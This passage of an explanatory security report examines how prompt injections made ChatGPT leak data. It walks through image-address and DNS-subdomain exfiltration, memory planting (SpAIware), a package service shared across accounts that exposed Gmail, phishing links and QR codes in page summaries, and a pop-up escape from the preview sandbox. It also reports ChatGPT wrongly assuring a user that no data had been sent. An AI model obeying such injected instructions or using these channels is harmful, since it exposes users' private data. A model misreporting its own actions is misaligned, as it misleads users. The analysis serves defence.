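These limits may also expire before an attack is over. Deep Research can work for half an hour, so a page cached for five minutes could be fetched again before it finishes. A ban on repeat visits within one session ends when the user starts a new chat. Radware's memory attack ran again in every new chat, so an attacker could collect a few characters each time.

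A more thorough form of caching would close the channel. If the crawler kept a full copy of each page, ChatGPT could read the copy without contacting the website, so the attacker would receive no request and couldn't tell which page ChatGPT had chosen. But copies go out of date, which matters for news, prices and train times. OpenAI could limit this problem by using copies only after ChatGPT has read something private, such as a mailbox, and fetching live pages the rest of the time.

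OpenAI has since offered a stricter optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the requests that ChatGPT can send to the outside world. Willison reported in 2026 that it was reaching personal accounts, including free ones. Limiting requests addresses the letter pages more directly than any test of the address, because an attacker can learn nothing from a request that ChatGPT never sends.

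## What happens when a link cannot be verified

When an address isn't in the crawler's record, OpenAI either blocks the request and tells ChatGPT to try another way, or warns the user and asks whether to go ahead. OpenAI doesn't say in its posts how it chooses between the two. The choice matters because an attacker can get past a warning by persuading the user to say yes, but after a block needs an address that passes the check.

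Blocking every unverified link would be safer but often unhelpful. If the user needs a document behind a login, no other website is likely to have it, so asking the user whether to open the link is the only way to let them reach it.

### The "Check this link is safe" dialog

OpenAI warns the user in a box titled "Check this link is safe" that the link isn't verified and may share data from the conversation with another site. The box shows the address and has options to copy or open the link. OpenAI advises anyone who notices something odd not to open it and to ask ChatGPT for another source or a summary instead.

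Copying the link lets the user delete the suspicious part of the address before pasting it into a browser. If they paste the whole link, the browser sends the same request as opening it would, so copying is no safer.

A link can contain personal information for a good reason. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user in London who asks where to find cars for sale nearby. ChatGPT offers a link to a car search whose URL ends in "London", and clicking it sends that location to the car site. A prompt injection could produce a similar link containing a bank balance, and the user has to judge whether the site should have that information.

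That judgment is easy when the address ends in "London", but much harder when the data is encoded, as in ShadowLeak. The user then sees only a string of letters and digits, and many harmless links contain similar strings. OpenAI said in March that it shows the user "the information that would be transmitted". An encoded address technically includes that information, but not in a form the user can read. OpenAI could decode common formats and display the result, but an attacker could then invent a less common one.

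### Safe Url across OpenAI's products

OpenAI described the wider strategy, Safe Url, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026). Safe Url is meant to detect when information that ChatGPT learned in a conversation would be sent to a third party. The public-index rule does this only indirectly, so a warning means that OpenAI doesn't recognize the address, not that it has found private data in it.

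OpenAI compares ChatGPT to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can give away. OpenAI wants similar limits on ChatGPT because it expects some prompt injections to succeed. It doubts that a filter can catch every malicious text, since recognizing a well-written attack is as hard as recognizing a lie.

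A block fits this comparison well because it works even after an attacker has deceived ChatGPT. A warning is weaker because the attacker can also deceive the user.

Safe Url also covers Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, where it applies to opening pages and saving bookmarks. OpenAI doesn't explain why bookmarks need a check, but the likely reason is that a hijacked agent could save an address containing private data, which would leak when the user clicked the bookmark, perhaps weeks later.

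In Deep Research, the strategy applies to the pages the agent opens and the searches it makes. The public-index rule is harder to apply to searches, because the agent writes each query for the task at hand and a crawler can't have recorded most of them beforehand. OpenAI must judge queries in some other way or trust the search service that receives them. It doesn't explain which in its March post.

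OpenAI takes a related approach to Canvas, a workspace for writing and code, and to ChatGPT apps, which other companies build to run inside ChatGPT. Programs in both can contact outside servers themselves. OpenAI runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can detect unexpected communication and prompt the user for consent.

OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* explains that a web preview may communicate with a third party unknown to OpenAI only after the user confirms. This permission seems broader than permission to open one link, because the user approves a recipient without necessarily seeing everything the preview will send.

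Many people can decide whether they recognize a company's name, which is still easier than what OpenAI asked of users in December 2024. Willison found that Canvas at the time warned users that Python code could make network requests and told them to review the code carefully before running it, which most people can't do.

The strategy protects only the products that use it. Embrace The Red warned that some OpenAI developers might not know about it and leave it out, as happened with url_safe in the iPhone and Mac apps. Such omissions are common in large companies, and OpenAI could make one each time it adds a new way for ChatGPT to contact a website.

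### How often people see the warning

OpenAI rejected lists of trusted sites partly because of warning fatigue, which implies that checking exact addresses should produce fewer warnings.

Checking exact addresses could plausibly produce fewer warnings than a list of trusted sites, because a crawler can record pages on millions of small sites that no one would put on a list. But it also creates some warnings that a list would avoid. For example, a link to a personalized search on a well-known shopping site might not match any recorded address. Whether users see fewer warnings overall depends on how much of the web the crawler has covered.

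OpenAI gave no figures in its January or March posts for how often the warning appears, how many warnings concern harmless links, or how many people open the link anyway. In March it referred to "rare cases", but those were cases in which an injection had convinced the agent, and they don't include warnings about harmless links.

If attacks are rare, people have even less reason to take the warnings seriously. As a made-up example, a user might see one warning a week and encounter one real attack in ten years. That user would see about 520 warnings, all but one of them false alarms. Any warning about a rare event has this problem unless false alarms are also very rare.

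The system's design produces some false alarms. Websites can ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and because OpenAI then has no record to check, it asks users for confirmation before they open any link to those sites. If a newspaper refuses the crawler for commercial reasons, its readers would see a warning for every article ChatGPT links to.

An app developer also complained about the warnings in *Verifying URLs used in apps*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The developer wrote that users of its app saw a warning every time they clicked a link to its website, called this "unnecessary friction" and said that apps from Booking.com and Uber didn't show the warning. A reply pointed to redirect_domains, a setting where developers list domains. If this setting removes the warning, OpenAI still relies on trusted domains inside apps. This one complaint shows that some users see the warnings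 repeatedly on ordinary links, but not how common the warnings are.

An attacker can also prepare the user for the warning. A prompt injection can influence the text around the link, so ChatGPT could tell the user that a security check will appear and that it is safe to continue. OpenAI's comparison with customer service applies here too, because people who expect a routine step are easier to mislead.

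Asking the user is still much better than in 2023, when an image could send out a conversation without the user doing anything. Some people will read the warning and stop. Those who don't want to rely on their own judgment may be able to turn on the stricter setting described in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, though they would lose some features.

### ChatGPhish and links from summarized pages

On 29 May 2026 the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, an attack in which ChatGPT displayed an attacker's links and images as part of a page summary. The attack used a Firefox feature that sends the page a user is reading to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.

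Permiso first added instructions to a README, the page that introduces a software project on GitHub. ChatGPT summarized the project correctly, then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to a site Permiso had chosen. The notice looked like a message from ChatGPT, and nothing showed that it came from the README. The attack also worked on an ordinary web page about Kosovo that Permiso hosted. Permiso didn't blame Firefox, which only passed the page along.

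In other versions, ChatGPT displayed an externally hosted image. One was a QR code stored in Amazon's cloud, and ChatGPT loaded another through a link shortener, which redirects a short address to a longer one.

When the answer appeared, the request for the image reached the attacker's server and revealed several things:

- the network address of the device making the request, which usually indicates a rough location and an internet provider or employer
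- the type of browser and operating system
- in some cases, the site that the request came from
- the exact time, which shows when ChatGPT produced the answer

Browsers send connection details whenever they load an outside image, and these details include no conversation text. Permiso titled its first report to OpenAI "Untrusted Markdown Rendering Leads to XSS, Phishing, and Data Exfiltration", but its published tests show only connection details being sent. To steal conversation text, an attacker would need ChatGPT to add the text to a web address or spell it out by choosing among many fixed images, and Permiso demonstrated neither method.

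The attacker gains more from the image when the page is on someone else's website. On the attacker's own website, the server already receives the visitor's network address and browser type when the page loads, so the image reveals little more than the visitor's use of ChatGPT. On GitHub, the attacker can't read the server logs, so the image provides information they couldn't otherwise get. Permiso suggested that an attacker could use the image to confirm that a particular target had read the page before attempting another attack.

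Permiso didn't explain why OpenAI's checks let the images through, but there are two likely reasons. The crawler may have recorded the image addresses, since they appeared on public pages. Or ChatGPT may have treated them as supplied by the user, because Firefox passed the page's text into the chat. A researcher could distinguish the two by repeating the test on a page the crawler can't reach. If the image still appeared, the second explanation would be more likely.

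Under either explanation, the images don't contradict OpenAI's guarantee, which covers private data in the address itself, because the attacker wrote these addresses in advance without knowing anything about the user. Phishing is the more serious problem, and the warning dialog is poorly suited to it. Permiso described the links as live and clickable but didn't say whether a warning appeared when someone clicked one. Even if one did, it would be about data in the address, while in phishing the attacker steals the password that the user types into a fake login page after clicking.

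A QR code avoids the dialog. ChatGPT checks the address of the picture but not the phishing address encoded in it, which opens on the user's phone. Browser protections on the computer, such as blocked-site lists and password managers that detect unfamiliar domains, don't check the phishing address either.

In this attack, the prompt injection comes first and produces the links and images. The Hacker News reversed this order when it wrote that the attack uses ChatGPT's trust in links and images to trigger prompt injections. The order matters because OpenAI could label text and links that come from a summarized page, or refuse to load images from it, even if it can't prevent every injection.

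### "Not reproducible", then "duplicate"

Permiso submitted its first report through Bugcrowd on 29 April 2026. The next day OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem because the report lacked detail, and the report was labeled "Not Reproducible". Permiso sent a new version on 1 May with fuller instructions and screenshots. That version was first labeled "Not Applicable" and then marked as a duplicate of an earlier report.

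The last entry in Permiso's timeline before publication is a follow-up on 7 May about the wider impact, including the QR codes and tracking. The timeline lists no reply or fix.

The "duplicate" label suggests that someone had reported the issue before Permiso did, so OpenAI probably already knew about it. The label doesn't show whether OpenAI considered the issue serious or planned to fix it. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* reported on 31 May that there appeared to be no fix, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced one since.

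eWeek advised people to avoid asking ChatGPT to summarize web pages, or to summarize only pages from sites they trust. The second suggestion would not have protected Permiso's imagined victim, because the README was on GitHub, a site that most programmers trust. eWeek's other advice is more useful: treat any link, image or QR code in a summary as untrusted until its source is clear.

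## Apps, previews and code tools outside the URL check

A URL check protects only the requests that pass through it. ChatGPT's website, phone and desktop apps, code tools and page previews contact other machines in different ways. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers found several routes for data to leave that bypassed OpenAI's URL checks.

### The iPhone and Mac apps

When url_safe appeared on ChatGPT's website in December 2023, Rehberger found that the iPhone app's then-current version, 1.2023.347, didn't have it. He expected that the Android app didn't either. The code that called url_safe was part of the website, so OpenAI had to write the call again for each app.

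An injection that failed when someone used ChatGPT on a laptop could still work, unchanged, when the same person used the phone app. The attacker didn't need to know in advance which one the person would use.

According to Embrace The Red, the Mac app that OpenAI released in 2024 also lacked the url_safe check. This omission is harder to excuse, because the check had already been running on the website for months.

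In September 2024 Rehberger published an attack on the Mac app that he named SpAIware. It combined the missing check with ChatGPT's memory feature:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page that contains hidden instructions.
2. The instructions make ChatGPT save a memory, which tells it to add an image to every later answer and put the conversation in the image's address.
3. ChatGPT reads the memory at the start of each new chat and does what it says.
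4. The Mac app loads the image without calling url_safe, and the attacker's server receives the text.

Rehberger's 2023 attack through custom instructions had the same lasting effect, but it required getting malicious text into the user's settings. With SpAIware, ChatGPT saved the text to memory itself after reading one malicious page. The memory carried over into new chats, so starting one didn't stop the attack.

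OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, about nine months after it added the URL check to the website and shortly before Rehberger published his findings. The fix stopped the app from leaking data through images, but later attacks by Rehberger and Tenable showed that outsiders could still plant memories.

### Domain-name lookups from the code container

ChatGPT can write and run Python code, for example to analyze a spreadsheet. The code runs in a container, an isolated Linux environment on OpenAI's servers. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes three safeguards meant to prevent data leaks. The container couldn't connect directly to the internet, and the search tool wouldn't send private chat content in a web address. Before a custom GPT could send data to another company's service, the user saw the data and its destination and had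 to approve the transfer.

The container could still look up domain names. Before a program contacts a website, it sends a query to the domain name system, or DNS, for the site's numerical address. The query passes along a chain of servers until it reaches one responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that last server and read every new name that anyone looks up under the domain.

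Check Point encoded pieces of the conversation as subdomains and had the container look them up in DNS. The container never connected to the attacker's website, so there was no page request to block. On ChatGPT's website, url_safe rejected most unfamiliar subdomains and would have caught the same trick in an image address, but the container's DNS lookups didn't go through url_safe.

Check Point doesn't say how much data this could carry, but the limits of DNS allow an estimate. A full domain name can have about 250 characters. If 200 of them hold data at five bits each, one lookup carries 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text. A 1,000-character summary of a conversation would then take eight lookups, compared with 1,000 requests when each fixed address stands for one letter.

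The attack started when the user pasted a malicious prompt into a chat. From then on, every new message in that chat could leak. Check Point suggested that an attacker could advertise the prompt as a productivity aid or a trick for unlocking paid features, because people expect such prompts to contain strange text.

An attacker could also put the instructions in a custom GPT. Check Point built one that acted as a personal doctor, and a test user gave it a PDF of laboratory results and described symptoms. The GPT's answer looked normal, but Check Point's server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. OpenAI doesn't let people who build GPTs read their users' conversations, so the leak also broke a privacy promise unrelated to web addresses.

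When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not. According to Check Point, the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it didn't flag the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's approval. If that is right, the block on ordinary connections made the model less likely to catch a transfer through the one route that remained.

DNS replies could also carry commands into the container, which gave the attacker remote control of the container on OpenAI's servers, but not of the user's own computer. The commands didn't pass through the model, so its safety training had no effect on them.

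OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The channel was therefore still at least partly open on 28 January, when OpenAI published its explanation of the public-index rule. That rule was sound, but it didn't apply to this leak, which involved no page request.

Check Point, which sells security products, concludes in *When AI Trust Breaks* that companies need an independent layer of security on top of what an AI vendor provides. Such a layer could inspect a prompt before an employee pastes it, but it couldn't have seen the lookups from the customer's side, because they left from OpenAI's servers.

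### A package service shared between accounts

Programs often depend on packages, which are ready-made software that developers download. ChatGPT's containers had no direct internet access, so OpenAI supplied packages through an internal service running JFrog Artifactory, a commercial product. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research reported in Alexey Bukhteyev's post *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* that two ChatGPT accounts could exchange data through this service.

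Containers from different accounts couldn't contact each other, but they all used the same package service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the service let a container attach notes, called properties, to a stored item, and any other container could read them. Check Point wrote a property from one account and read it from another moments later. When data was too large for one property, Check Point split it up.

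eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to get the victim's ChatGPT to look for such notes. The victim could paste a malicious prompt, continue a shared conversation that already contained one, or use a custom GPT with the instruction in its settings. The rest of the attack took one ordinary message:

1. The attacker uses their own ChatGPT account to leave a command in the package service.
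2. The victim sends a message, and ChatGPT answers it.
3. While working on the answer, ChatGPT also reads the attacker's command, which in Check Point's test told it to fetch email from the victim's connected Gmail account.
4. ChatGPT writes the email data to the package service.
5. The attacker's account reads it from there.

The data reached the attacker through OpenAI's own systems, so the attacker didn't need a server, and even a perfect check on outgoing web requests would have missed the leak.

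The victim could have noticed a small "Talked to Gmail" label, but Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that it appeared with the answer, after ChatGPT had read the mail. The "Always ask" setting, which makes ChatGPT get approval before a connected app acts, offers a better chance of stopping such an attack, provided the user wonders why an unrelated question needs access to Gmail.

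CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) dates the discovery to June and overstates the flaw's reach by reporting that ChatGPT mistakenly let some Gmail users read other people's mail. The attacker had to get an instruction into the victim's session, and could reach only what that session had permission to read. The channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service involved.

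An earlier problem with containers was smaller because each user had a separate one, whereas the package service connected different users. Embrace The Red's *Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs* showed that all the GPTs one person used shared that person's container, so a GPT written by a stranger could read or overwrite files the person had given to another GPT. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

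### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI had meanwhile introduced Lockdown Mode, a setting that removes many of the ways ChatGPT can contact the outside world. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions, where an administrator assigns it to chosen members. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to businesses that manage their own subscriptions and to personal accounts, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) lists as Free, Go, Plus and Pro. Users of these accounts can turn it on under Security in their settings.

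OpenAI says most people don't need it, and names executives and security teams at prominent organizations as examples of those who might. Its help page describes the following changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate images |
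| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Canvas | Users can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, but can work on files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes to outside services where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing | No change |
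| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | No change to its network access |

The limit on browsing is the most important change for preventing leaks through web addresses. ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI has already stored, and "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". This stops even the letter-by-letter leak through public pages, but search results may be out of date or missing.

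OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that they work the same way every time, whatever the model outputs. The Canvas restriction also has no approval step, so an attacker can't persuade the user to give approval by mistake.

The user can still turn the mode off for a single chat. An injection in an uploaded file could make ChatGPT reply that the job requires live browsing and explain where the switch is. Someone who chose the mode because they handle sensitive material is probably more suspicious than most, but losing useful features every day also gives them a reason to switch it off.

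Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app in company accounts, because some companies depend on them, so administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing any action that writes to an outside service if an attacker might see the result. For example, a hijacked ChatGPT with permission to comment on a public GitHub project could post a secret there for anyone to read, without putting it in a web address.

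Willison (2026) argued that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI came close to agreeing when it introduced the mode, saying that some features with network access carry risks that the industry's defenses don't yet fully address. It began labeling those features "Elevated Risk". OpenAI doesn't promise complete protection even with the mode on, and lists enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

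The two container channels show why that caution was necessary. OpenAI's list of restrictions doesn't include running code on uploaded files. OpenAI announced the mode a week before it finished fixing the DNS channel, and nothing on the list would obviously have closed that channel. The limits on live app access could have kept the package-service attack from reaching a personal user's Gmail, but they don't cover the conversation or uploaded files.

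### A pop-up window that escaped the preview

The first published bypass of Lockdown Mode used HTML previews, which the list of restrictions also leaves out. ChatGPT can write a web page in HTML and show a working preview of it inside the chat. Because the preview runs code that an attacker may have influenced, OpenAI put it in a sandbox. The page couldn't read the user's ChatGPT cookies or stored data, and it needed the user's approval to contact an outside server.

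The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports Check Point's explanation of the flaw. The preview consisted of frames, which are web pages displayed inside other web pages. OpenAI intercepted the previewed page's attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox still allowed pop-up windows and let them run outside its restrictions. Check Point added another frame within the page, where OpenAI's interception didn't apply, and opened a window from there. Because the new window ran outside the sandbox, it could contact an attacker's server even with Lockdown Mode on.

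A malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat could start the attack. People using a browser had to open the preview themselves, according to the Russian news report *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*. In ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app for Windows and macOS, chatting with the attacker's GPT was enough. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* explains that Classic's built-in browser opened a window whenever a page requested one, without waiting for a click. The user's messages then went to the attacker with no sign on the screen.

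An attacker could also use the window for fraud. Check Point could display a fake ChatGPT update under the app's own icon, though the victim still had to click to download the malware. If the user was logged out, the attacker could send the main window to a fake login page and collect the password.

TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* and the other reports describe the theft of chat data. The TechRadar article doesn't support its headline's claim that the researchers gained access to an "entire chat history", and Clubic's account concerns messages exchanged with the malicious GPT.

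On 18 September 2026, OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions that had made the attack possible. Check Point retried the attack, found that it no longer worked, and published its findings on 5 November. A week earlier, a company called Parameter Labs had described a separate flaw in the same preview feature. A victim who opened a shared ChatGPT link and clicked the preview once could lose control of their account, because the attacker's code ran with the access of the victim's logged-in session.

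The bypass exposes a weakness in Lockdown Mode's design. The mode turns off particular features, so any feature left on needs its own protection. The preview's only protection was its sandbox, which failed. Using stored web pages couldn't help because it only affects what OpenAI's servers request, and the pop-up ran on the user's computer.

OpenAI could have made Lockdown Mode show HTML only as text, so that no page could run and open a window. People who had already given up Deep Research and live browsing would probably not have missed the previews much. But it is hard to know in advance which harmless-looking feature needs to be restricted. OpenAI had recognized that code in Canvas might make outside connections and removed the option to approve them, but the preview could also run code.

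### How far Rehberger's warning reaches

In 2026 Rehberger said the "final real-world risk" was that some OpenAI developers would leave out the address checks, a problem he had often seen in his own work.

The iPhone and Mac apps fit his description. The fix was also simple, because the URL check already existed and the developers only had to connect the apps to it.

His warning explains less about the code container. Even a developer who understood url_safe and the public-index rule couldn't have applied them to a DNS lookup, which isn't a request for a page, or to a note in a package service, which never left OpenAI's network. OpenAI instead had to restrict which names the container could look up and prevent one customer's container from reading what another's had written. The developers needed to ask whether anything in the container could carry information to another person, not only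 whether a web address was safe.

In the HTML preview, by contrast, the developers had isolated the page, required consent for outside connections and intercepted new windows. But the underlying permissions allowed what the interception was supposed to prevent. Someone surveying which OpenAI products had a sandbox would have counted the preview as protected.

Rehberger's 2023 advice to enforce such checks on OpenAI's servers would help with some of this. OpenAI can send all traffic from its own machines through one controlled exit, which would protect new tools even if their developers forgot to add the checks. The exit would have to cover DNS lookups as well as page requests. It wouldn't separate customers who share an internal service, and it couldn't control traffic from a window on a user's laptop.

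OpenAI still depends on every app on users' devices behaving correctly, and the preview attack didn't work the same way in all of them. In a browser, the user had to open a preview, but in ChatGPT Classic the user didn't have to do anything. According to TechRadar, OpenAI fixed the flaw on its servers, so people using Classic didn't have to install an update. OpenAI plans to shut down Classic on 30 January 2027.
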